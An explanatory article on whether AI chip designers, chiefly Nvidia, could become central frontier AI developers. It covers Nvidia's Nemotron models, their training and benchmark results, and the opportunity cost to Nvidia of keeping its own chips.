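# Whether AI chip designers could become central developers of advanced AI or remain suppliers

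## AI chip designers, AI developers and what "central" means

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A few companies design such chips, and mostly different companies use them to train the most capable models. Nvidia, by far the largest seller, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to late October 2026, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, are among the heaviest users of AI chips.

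The two businesses are close enough that companies have started to cross over. Several AI developers now design chips. Nvidia trains models, invests in AI developers and has agreed to buy the main website where people share models. Whether Nvidia or another chip designer could become a central developer of advanced AI or will remain a supplier depends largely on costs and incentives. It also depends on what "central" means, since a company can greatly influence AI without training any important models.

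### From design file to trained model

Nvidia owns no chip factories, which makes it a "fabless" company. *Examining the Source of Nvidia's Power in the AI Industry* (Kirkwood, 2025) dates the split between fabless designers and foundries, which manufacture other firms' designs, to the late 1980s, when chips were becoming too complex and costly for most firms to do both jobs. Nvidia's engineers produce a file that describes the layout of the chip. According to Dwarkesh Patel in *Jensen Huang*, an interview with Nvidia's co-founder, Nvidia sends the file to the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which makes the chips and packages them with memory from other suppliers. A manufacturer in Taiwan then assembles the finished racks.

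Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) names the companies at each step of production. TSMC and Samsung make the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. A packaging technique called CoWoS mounts processor and memory side by side on a common base so data can move between them quickly. Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble and test the products. Nvidia pays these companies for parts and work, sometimes through orders it cannot cancel, and bears the risk of unsold stock. It held $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July 2026.

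When Nvidia sells a chip, the buyer becomes its owner. Nvidia (2026) distinguished two kinds of customer in its quarterly report of August 2026. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and some AI developers, and indirect customers buy Nvidia products through them. A cloud company can therefore buy chips directly from Nvidia or buy machines containing them from a server maker. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan, where many server makers are based, accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July, though the machines may have gone to other countries.

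Most AI chips end up with the hyperscalers, the few largest operators of data centres. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, lists five in the United States: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta have a major business renting out part of this computing power.

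AI developers usually rent the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which is a "neocloud", a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Anthropic has rented mainly from Google and Amazon. So by the time a chip is used to train a model, its designer has normally sold it and been paid.

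A chip designer can also rent back chips it has sold. Nvidia, for example, has agreed to sell hardware to some neoclouds and to rent computing capacity from them. Its rental commitment shrinks as other customers take up the capacity, or as Nvidia uses it for its own research and development.

### Merchant designers, in-house designers and integration

Nvidia and AMD are merchant chip designers, meaning they design AI chips mainly to sell to others. Broadcom also sells to others, but much of its AI business is helping customers turn their own plans into chips that a foundry can make. Google is the best-known such customer. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are in-house chip designers, meaning they design AI chips mainly for their own data centres.

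Nvidia lists both kinds among its competitors. It names AMD, Intel and China's Huawei as chip suppliers, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu as cloud companies with internal design teams. Huawei is on both lists. Google is also becoming harder to classify, since Anthropic had only rented its TPUs before but planned to buy a large number in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

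The hyperscalers that design their own chips are also Nvidia's largest customers. Hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or about 55%. If either side expands into the other's business, it will be competing with companies it still needs to trade with.

Economists call a supplier's move into its customers' business forward integration, and a customer's move into its supplier's business backward integration. Nvidia integrates forward when it trains models that compete for the same users as its customers' models. OpenAI is integrating backward by developing its own accelerator, Titan. Many companies integrate only partially, through investments and long contracts. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) mapped 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain and found that partnerships were the usual link between AI developers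 and cloud companies. He tentatively attributes this partly to developers' need to secure enough computing power for large training runs.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, told Patel that Nvidia should do "as much as needed, as little as possible". Nvidia built its own programming tools because, in his view, nobody else would have. It has not become a large cloud company because many others want to be one. Under the same rule, Nvidia would train only the models it thinks would not otherwise exist, and leave the frontier to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The policy is coherent, but any other answer would alarm Nvidia's largest customers, so Huang's statement is weak evidence of what Nvidia would do if the incentives changed.

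### Four tests of a central developer

A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. A central developer is a frontier developer on whose models or decisions the course of advanced AI substantially depends. Four tests help to tell whether a company is one:

1. It trains models at the frontier.
2. It directs a large share of computing power to its own AI research.
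3. Many people or companies use its models.
4. Others cannot easily replace it.

A company must train frontier models to count as a central developer. It can meet the other tests to varying degrees.

The frontier itself is a level of capability, which is hard to measure directly, so analysts often start from training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, written FLOP. A standard approximation is

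C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the words and fragments of words on which it trains. The 6 comes from counting operations. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

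The word "active" matters because many recent models use a design called mixture of experts. In these models, a small routing component sends each token through only a few of many alternative blocks of parameters, the "experts". The active parameters are the ones a given token passes through. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens would require 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, of training compute. If every token used all the parameters, the figure would be twenty times higher, so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute.

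The formula is rough because it omits some of the computation needed for long texts and much of the computation used in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates many attempts at a task and training favours the better ones. Compute also doesn't translate directly into capability, because a developer with better methods gets more from the same number of operations.

It also covers only the run that produces the finished model, which can be a small part of the computing a developer does. One Nvidia H100, a GPU that analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A hundred thousand of them would finish the hypothetical run above in under two days, and frontier developers have far more than that. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research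 and experiments rather than final training runs. Research computing therefore needs a separate test, because a company with enough computing power for one large run may not have enough for the thousands of experiments that show which run is worth doing.

Epoch AI's median estimates of computing power at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The margins of error are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, whose figure could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million. The totals cover computing power used both for research and to serve users. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025.

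A "large share" can be smaller than the phrase suggests. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so its research took perhaps 5 to 7%. Owning chips is also different from directing them to research. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents at the time, and Google DeepMind used roughly a third of that. The rest went to Google's other products and to cloud customers, some of whom compete with Google DeepMind.

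The leading companies are easy to identify by how many people use their models. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is harder to count because their developers do not see most of it. Use of a company's chips should not count toward this measure. Nearly everyone who uses AI depends indirectly on Nvidia hardware, but that makes Nvidia a widely used supplier, and OpenAI still decides how ChatGPT behaves.

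People most often confuse the two roles when they consider replaceability. Nvidia is very hard to replace as a supplier. Kirkwood attributes this largely to CUDA, the software platform through which programmers use Nvidia's GPUs. Two decades of tools and code depend on CUDA, and moving to another chip means rewriting or relearning much of that. Patel objected to Huang that this argument is weakest for the most important customers, the largest AI developers, which can afford to write their own low-level software. Two of the three leading models, Claude and Gemini, were trained on TPUs. Huang replied that Anthropic is a unique instance, not a trend. But even one such instance at the frontier shows that a determined developer can do much of its work without Nvidia, though most smaller companies could not.

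Whichever of them is right, the dispute concerns Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia stopped selling them tomorrow, AI development would slow almost everywhere. If it stopped training models, the effect would depend on how good those models are and who else offers similar ones. Frontier developers look less central by the same test than their size suggests, because a customer of OpenAI could switch to Anthropic or Google within weeks for many everyday tasks.

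### Five roles

There are several roles between selling chips and developing frontier models. The table groups the main companies by the role that best describes their influence on advanced AI in late 2026. For comparison, it also includes developers that do not sell chips.

| Role | What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pure supplier | Sells chips or design services and trains no significant general-purpose models | Broadcom |
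| Supplier that publishes demonstration models | Releases models mainly to show what its chips can do and help customers start using them | AMD, Huawei |
| Financier and gatekeeper | Funds AI developers, or controls chips, cloud capacity or distribution that they need | Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft |
| Leading open-weight developer | Trains models that rank among the best that anyone can download | Alibaba |
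| Frontier developer | Trains models at or near the highest capability of the day | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI |

The rows run from least to most direct involvement in building advanced models. This is not a ranking of power, since a financier that can decide which developers get enough chips may matter more than a company that publishes an excellent free model. The roles also overlap. Amazon and Microsoft both train their own models, but they have influenced the most advanced models more through Anthropic and OpenAI, which they have funded and supplied with computing power.

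Nvidia is the hardest company to place. It clearly fits the financier's row: in August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments connected with data centres for OpenAI in Ohio, and in return the site will use Nvidia's AI hardware exclusively, with limited exceptions. Whether Nvidia also fits the gatekeeper part of the role is more contested. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced a $12.93 billion purchase of the site where more than 18 million people share and find models, and promised that its users would not have to run anything on Nvidia chips. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

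Nvidia also publishes open models, including the Nemotron family for AI agents. If these are good enough, Nvidia belongs a row further down, beside Alibaba. No merchant designer has yet reached the last row. The chip designers in that row, Google and Meta, built their chips mainly for themselves and had large businesses to run on them.

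## The models Nvidia trains and how they compare with the frontier

Nemotron, Nvidia's family of general-purpose language models, mainly determines whether the company already ranks beside Alibaba as an open-weight developer. Nvidia also trains models for robots, driverless vehicles and biology, but only Nemotron does the same kind of work as ChatGPT or Claude. The largest current Nemotron model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June 2026. It is a good open model, but it trails the best Chinese open models on many hard tasks and the best closed models by a wider margin.

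### From Llama to Nemotron 3

Nvidia often built its earlier Nemotron models on other companies' open models, such as Meta's Llama, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Open Models To Power High-Efficiency Agentic AI*. Meta had already done the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Nvidia added post-training, a shorter stage that teaches a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. This saved Nvidia most of the computing, but Meta largely determined the quality of the starting model.

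There were exceptions. In June 2024 Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, which it had trained from scratch on 9 trillion tokens. (Despite the name, this model predates Nemotron 3 and does not belong to the Nemotron 4 family that Nvidia announced in 2026.)

Nvidia (2025) announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025 in three sizes, called Nano, Super and Ultra. Nvidia trained all three itself, and it publishes much of the training data and recipes along with the weights. It released Nano immediately, Super in March 2026 and Ultra three months later. Nvidia's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* describes Super's design. Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充* (2026) lists the models in the 3.5 generation, which are smaller and intended for particular uses.

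| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion |

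Nvidia trained Super VL, a smaller model that also handles images and video, to imitate Ultra, a technique called distillation. Ultra is therefore the best measure of what Nvidia can do and the source of some of its later models.

### Training Nemotron 3 Ultra

Blakeman, Thomas, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, describe the training in far more detail than closed developers usually give. Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model. Its expert layers have 512 experts each, and the router sends each token through 22 of them, so a token passes through only a tenth of the parameters. Nvidia pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens of varied text and then on 5 trillion of higher quality. The standard approximation gives

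C = 6 × (55 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The computing power that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 could in principle do this much arithmetic in under three hours. Every token passed through all 340 billion parameters of Nvidia's 2024 model, so the same formula gives about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, nearly three times Ultra's figure. Better methods and data account for much of the improvement in Nvidia's models since then.

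The formula counts only the 20 trillion tokens that led to the finished model. Nvidia also had to discard some work because training diverged twice, meaning that the model's prediction error began to rise when it should have been falling.

The first divergence came at around 8 trillion tokens, and Blakeman and colleagues traced it to numerical precision. During training, each chip keeps a running total of the changes to the model computed from its share of the data, and the chips then combine their totals. Nvidia had switched these totals from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers for the model's output layer to reduce the data the chips exchange. The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1.

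This mattered because Ultra has two extra components that learn to predict tokens further ahead, and Nvidia gives their contributions very little weight. These contributions practically disappeared when the chips added them to much larger numbers. One component's error started to spike before the main error did. Nvidia went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and restored the 32-bit totals, and training recovered.

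Nobody has explained the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Training still diverged after engineers switched to 16-bit numbers throughout, which suggests that the 4-bit numbers Nvidia uses for much of Ultra's arithmetic were not the cause. The engineers found two warning signs. The router was sending more and more tokens to a few experts in the first expert layer. The internal signals in the early layers had begun to spike sharply at around 11 trillion tokens, long before the error rose.

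Nvidia returned to the copy of the model from around 15 trillion tokens and immediately began to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters. Developers normally do this near the end of training. Lowering it over the next 5 trillion or 10 trillion tokens both helped, and Nvidia chose the shorter schedule, stopping at 20 trillion tokens. The longer one would have brought training compute to about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The instability therefore probably led Nvidia to train the model less, but Nvidia could have continued past 20 trillion tokens.

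OpenAI and Google rarely publish such details, so it is hard to tell whether they would have avoided these problems. But Nvidia had not seen the same pattern of internal signals in Nano or Super, and knowing its own chips did not help it predict what would happen in a model more than four times the size of Super. It even had some difficulties with the hardware. Its reinforcement-learning software at first ignored which GPUs shared a rack, and fixing this made the whole process 20% faster. Frontier developers gain this knowledge through many large runs, and a company doesn't automatically gain it by selling chips.

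### Teacher models from other developers

Nvidia relied much more on other companies in post-training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates worked examples, and many of Nvidia's examples came from other developers' open-weight models.

| Developer | Teacher models | Examples they produced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3.2, V4 Pro and others | 3.7 million mathematics samples, about 370,000 sessions of command-line work, scientific reasoning |
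| MiniMax | M2.1, M2.5 | Web searches and software repairs |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | Chat replies and especially difficult web searches |
| Alibaba | Several Qwen3 models | Software repairs, and some questions for pretraining |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 3.5 million samples of competitive programming |

All but OpenAI are Chinese. Nvidia used outside models even in its own specialities. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b helped produce about 100,000 examples of code for Nvidia GPUs. They also wrote descriptions for examples of the code engineers use to specify a chip's logic. Nvidia contributed its own expertise by testing the GPU code, rejecting programs that failed to compile or gave wrong answers and keeping the fastest of the rest.

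After fine-tuning, Nvidia used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It then trained more than ten specialised teacher models in areas such as software engineering and web search, most of them from versions of Ultra. The main model attempted tasks in every area, and the relevant teacher scored its attempts token by token. In principle, this method lets a developer improve its model without outside help, but Nvidia's general-reasoning teacher learned from a set of worked examples, more than 90% of which came from DeepSeek's V4 models.

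That specialist scored 32.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 34.5%. It beat DeepSeek on a test of olympiad mathematics, 92.5% to 88.0%, so a model can overtake the one it learns from. But Ultra gained little from the specialist on the expert questions, rising from 25.6% to 26.7%, which closed only 17% of the gap between them. Blakeman and colleagues think this is because the specialist had learned from DeepSeek's examples and Ultra had not. Scoring the main model's own attempts works poorly when that model rarely tries the right line of reasoning.

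Pretraining is stronger evidence of Nvidia's independence. Before post-training, Ultra scored 79.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 69.2% for the best of four other open models at the same stage. Those scores make Ultra look somewhat better than it is, because Nvidia's training data included synthetic questions modelled on the training portions of many public benchmarks. In an experiment on another Nemotron model, adding questions of this kind raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8% to 41.9%. Nvidia kept the actual test questions out, but training on similar questions can raise a score more than it raises general ability.

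Nvidia can train a strong base model, but it has not yet shown that it can turn one into a leading finished model without its rivals' output. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, Nvidia could keep using the models it has already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date. It would then have to generate better training examples itself, as a frontier developer must.

### Accuracy against open and closed rivals

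Blakeman and colleagues compare the finished model with six open rivals under the same conditions. The table gives Ultra's score in per cent on a selection of the tests, alongside the best score from any of the six rivals.

| Test | What it measures | Ultra | Best rival | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.4 | 61.3 | −16.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert-level questions | 26.7 | 37.7 | −11.0 |
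| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks carried out by typed commands | 56.4 | 67.2 | −10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 70.7 | 76.2 | −5.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 87.0 | 91.0 | −4.0 |
| PinchBench | Work as a coding agent | 90.0 | 91.3 | −1.3 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 81.7 | 82.0 | −0.3 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | Retrieving information from very long texts | 94.7 | 94.2 | +0.5 |
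| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoiding false answers | 78.7 | 74.4 | +4.3 |

Ultra came last of the seven models on SWE-bench Verified. It did best on long texts and on avoiding false answers. However, Nvidia trained Ultra to decline when unsure, and it answered only 24.1% of the questions in the false-answer test correctly, compared with 46.8% for the best rival. The PinchBench result is more impressive than it looks because Nvidia kept that test out of development and ran it once, on the finished model, so the company could not have tuned Ultra to it.

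The choice of tests affects how Ultra compares with other models. For the launch, Nvidia published a shorter comparison with GLM-5.1 from Z.ai, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot and Qwen3.5 from Alibaba. Ultra beats Qwen3.5 on all seven tests, but the comparison leaves out SWE-bench, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. Ultra doesn't lead overall even on these seven tests. On GDPval-AA, a rating of professional work devised by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, it scores 1,448, behind GLM-5.1 at 1,594 and Kimi K2.6 at 1,508. Nvidia's main claim for Ultra is that it generates text much faster than models of similar accuracy.

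Neither comparison includes a closed model, but Nvidia's advice to customers implies that the best ones are ahead. When it announced Nemotron 3, Nvidia said developers relied on proprietary models for the most advanced reasoning and on open models to reduce costs. At Ultra's launch, it recommended frontier models for complex planning and efficient models for routine work, although it also presented Ultra as suitable for planning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard Deliver Faster, Smarter, More Efficient* (Briski, 2026) introduced free software that sends each request to the most suitable model, whether open, proprietary or Nvidia's own. Nvidia would have less reason to offer this software if it expected its own model to be the most suitable for most requests.

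Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* reports that leading Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi are often just a few months behind their closed Western counterparts. In Nvidia's launch comparison, Ultra scored 54% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 13 points below Kimi K2.6. So at its release Ultra was probably more than a few months behind the best closed models at the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests. This estimate is rough because it combines a general remark about the gap between Chinese and Western models with a benchmark comparison of Ultra and Kimi.

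Mathematics offers a more direct comparison. Nvidia used Ultra in a system that wrote 128 candidate proofs per problem, then checked and refined them over several rounds. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same score in July 2025, when the problems were new, about eleven months before Ultra came out. Ultra's developers had much longer to prepare, so if anything eleven months understates the gap in this skill. Nvidia has released nothing larger since, and closed models have continued to improve.

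### Nemotron 4 and the Nemotron Coalition

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in a new family, would come out in early 2027, followed by Ultra and Lightning versions. Nvidia promised that Super would use a new architecture, generate text five times as fast, and reach "frontier accuracy" in coding and office work. Tom's Hardware reports that CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Salesforce have seen accuracy gains of up to 60% when adapting the model to their own tasks. Such figures depend heavily on the task and the starting point, and outsiders can't check them until Nvidia releases the model.

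The largest Nemotron 4 model could have at least 1 trillion parameters, according to employees whom the technology publication The Information interviewed in August. Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival leading AI models* (2026) relays that report and adds that Nvidia had not finished the final training run and did not confirm the details. Some employees thought the model could be ready by late autumn. By December, Nvidia was promising only Super, for the following year.

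Training a trillion-parameter model would not by itself put Nvidia at the frontier. If one parameter in ten were active, as in Ultra, and Nvidia trained on 40 trillion tokens, the training compute would be 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than four times the compute used for Ultra and only about a third more than Nvidia used for its 2024 model. The number of tokens and the post-training will matter at least as much as the parameter count.

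Nvidia is also sharing some of the work of developing its models through the Nemotron Coalition, which it launched in March 2026 with eight other companies: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab (Nvidia, 2026). Several of them train their own models. Nvidia provides computing power through its DGX Cloud service, and members contribute data and expertise. Nvidia said the coalition's first model would be the basis of Nemotron 4. By December the coalition also included the South Korean internet company NAVER and two cybersecurity firms, and Nvidia was describing Nemotron 4 as built with the coalition's "data, expertise and domain intelligence".

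The second description suggests a smaller role for the members. Tom's Hardware also sees the coalition more as a way to build support for open models than to share authorship. Nvidia remains the developer because it runs the computers, releases the models under its own name and sets the timetable. Through the coalition, it gets access to specialised data it would have trouble collecting itself, especially records of how programmers and security analysts work.

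Nvidia already has a large model team. The Information counted more than 570 authors on the company's most recent major model paper and expected more people to work on Nemotron 4, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Nemotron 3.5 Just Launched, But A Bigger 1 Trillion Parameter Model*. Not everyone listed is a full-time model researcher, since such papers also credit people who worked on data, software and the computing cluster. Still, Nvidia wouldn't need hundreds of people just to show that its chips can train a model.

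### Models from other merchant designers

AMD and the American chip company Cerebras have also trained language models from scratch, but the best-known examples are much smaller. Cerebras published Cerebras-GPT, seven models with up to 13 billion parameters, in March 2023 to show how easily its unusually large chips could train them. AMD published Instella, a model with 3 billion parameters, in March 2025. AMD trained it on about 4 trillion tokens using its own MI300X GPUs, with roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train Ultra. Both projects were useful demonstrations for possible buyers, and AMD also gave researchers its data and code. Neither project made its company a competitor to the developers of leading models, open or closed.

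### Nvidia and the four tests

Nvidia does not yet train general-purpose models at the frontier, so it does not meet the one requirement for being a central developer. Nemotron 4 could change this, but the only version with a release date, Super, is not the largest in the family.

The computing power Nvidia devotes to Nemotron also looks modest for a central developer. Blakeman and colleagues mention reinforcement-learning jobs on more than 3,000 GPUs. The GPUs were newer than the H100, but even if each did the work of five H100s, 3,000 of them would amount to less than 1% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia surely had other experiments running. The Information reported that it could use much more in the future, up to $7 billion of cloud computing through fiscal 2028, so Nvidia could improve fastest on this test.

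How much companies use Nvidia's models is harder to judge. Nvidia named 13 early adopters when it announced Nemotron 3, among them Accenture, Palantir, Siemens and Zoom, but a company can appear on such a list after trying a model for one small task. Perplexity, another of the 13, said it sends some requests to open models such as Nemotron and others to proprietary ones.

That also makes it fairly easy to replace. Most users could switch to GLM, Kimi or Qwen and get similar or better results. The main exceptions are organisations that can't or won't use Chinese models, because Nvidia is one of the few large American companies that still publish open ones. Researchers would also miss the training data and recipes, which are published less often than open weights. Nvidia's model beats Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on some tests and loses to it on others, so Nvidia belongs beside Alibaba among the leading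 open-weight developers.

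## What computing power costs the company that designs the chips

Nvidia uses little computing power for its own models compared with what it sells. It pays only what its chips cost to make, while OpenAI and Anthropic pay full price, either directly or through the rent they pay a cloud company. But as long as customers will buy every chip Nvidia can get, using one means giving up a sale. That removes most of the advantage, so using far more computing power itself would be harder for Nvidia than people often argue.

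### Production cost and lost sales

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production costs. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to July 2026, when it spent $24.1 billion producing what it sold for $96.2 billion. At that margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs $10,000 to produce.

The 75% is an average over everything Nvidia sells, including networking equipment and graphics cards. Production cost covers silicon, memory, assembly, testing and shipping, but not design. Nvidia spent another $7.1 billion on research and development that quarter. The cost of designing a chip is the same however many Nvidia makes, so it doesn't add to the cost of making one more.

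Opportunity cost is what a company gives up by using a resource itself. Suppose Nvidia spends $10,000 to make a chip that it prices at $40,000. If a customer is waiting to buy the chip, keeping it costs Nvidia the full $40,000, which is the $10,000 it spent plus the $30,000 profit it gives up. If nobody wants the chip at that price, Nvidia gives up no sale, and keeping the chip costs only the $10,000.

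Many cases fall in between, because a customer who has to wait may still buy later. If q is the probability that keeping a chip loses a sale, then

cost of keeping a chip = (1 − m)P + q × m × P

If q is one half, the chip in the example costs Nvidia $25,000. Nvidia's cost advantage over a customer who pays full price is (1 − q) × m × P, which is zero when every chip has a buyer (q = 1).

Normally, a high margin would make computing power cheap for Nvidia. A company that charges four times its production cost usually has to cut the price for everyone to sell more chips. It can use an extra chip itself without cutting prices, so it pays only the production cost for that chip. But when customers are queuing at the current price, Nvidia gives up a sale at that price for every chip it keeps.

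### How scarce Nvidia's chips are

Customers have been waiting for Nvidia's chips throughout 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026), customers' forecasts in August implied that demand would double the following year, while Nvidia thought its suppliers could support growth of about 70%. Jensen Huang told analysts that growth would be "a lot, a lot higher" without supply limits. Management expected the shortage to last until at least the end of Nvidia's fiscal 2028, in January 2028.

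By November Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to 75%, but its finance chief, Colette Kress, said demand still exceeded supply (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Nvidia had been absorbing higher component costs to honour prices it had already agreed. It expected its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter and planned new prices for fiscal 2028.

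Nvidia's purchases are better evidence of the demand it expects than its statements to investors, because companies like to tell investors that demand is strong. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mainly because it was buying memory several years ahead. The October total includes $203 billion for fiscal 2028. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders, but it probably would not have tripled its commitments in six months if it doubted its sales.

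Rents are further evidence of this. A chip normally earns less as it ages, but Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. These figures come from Kress, though the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz also told Observer that cloud companies were earning more from Nvidia chips than most people had expected. However, Tom's Hardware reported in December that GPU rents were falling in some parts of the world.

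Nvidia's own researchers have to compete for chips too, as happens at a company when q is close to 1. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied deep-learning research and works on Nemotron, said at a conference in April 2026 that Huang often refused internal teams more GPUs because customers had already bought them all, according to VnEconomy's *Nvidia cũng thiếu chip*.

### The chips for one frontier run

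Even at full price, Nvidia could easily afford the chips for one large training run. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, about fifteen times the training compute of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and assume that

- each chip performs 1.6 × 10^15 useful operations a second, four times the figure for an H100;
- the run lasts 90 days;
- a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to produce.

The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (1.6 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 17 million chip-hours

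About 8,000 chips could finish the work in 90 days (2,160 hours). They would cost $80 million to produce and sell for $320 million, which is 0.3% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

The assumed price is probably too low for a complete system with its networking and other processors. Peddie reports in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* that Kress estimated each generation of hardware at OpenAI's planned Ohio site could amount to roughly 1.5 million GPUs and $150–200 billion of revenue, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. At those prices the 8,000 chips would sell for $0.8–1.1 billion, still only about 1% of a quarter's data-centre revenue. The higher price may partly reflect later and faster chips, and the run would need fewer of those.

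The chips' purchase price also overstates the cost of a single run, because Nvidia would still have the chips afterwards. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $87 million. Lack of money is not the obstacle, since Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks in the quarter to October.

### The chips for a frontier developer

A developer needs far more chips than its final training run uses, because it also runs experiments and serves users. The table below compares one run with larger requirements. The second row assumes that experiments use nine times as much computing as the final run. The third row converts Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, 1.74 million H100 equivalents, into the faster chips used in the example. The last row uses Kress's estimate for complete systems, so its price per chip is higher.

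| Use | Chips | Sale price | Production cost at a 75% margin | Sale price as a share of one quarter's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 8,000 | $0.32 billion | $0.08 billion | 0.3% |
| The run and its experiments, all within 90 days | 80,000 | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion | 3% |
| All of OpenAI's computing at the end of 2025 | 435,000 | $17.4 billion | $4.4 billion | 16% |
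| One generation of hardware at the Ohio site | 1.5 million | $150–200 billion | $38–50 billion | 139–186% |

Nvidia wouldn't have to match all of OpenAI's computing to train frontier models, because its models are open and it can leave much of the work of serving users to cloud companies. Matching half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, roughly the part it used for research, would take about 218,000 of the assumed chips. Nvidia would give up $8.7 billion of sales by keeping that many, or 8% of one quarter's data-centre revenue. If the chips were valued at the price of complete systems, the share would be 20–27%.

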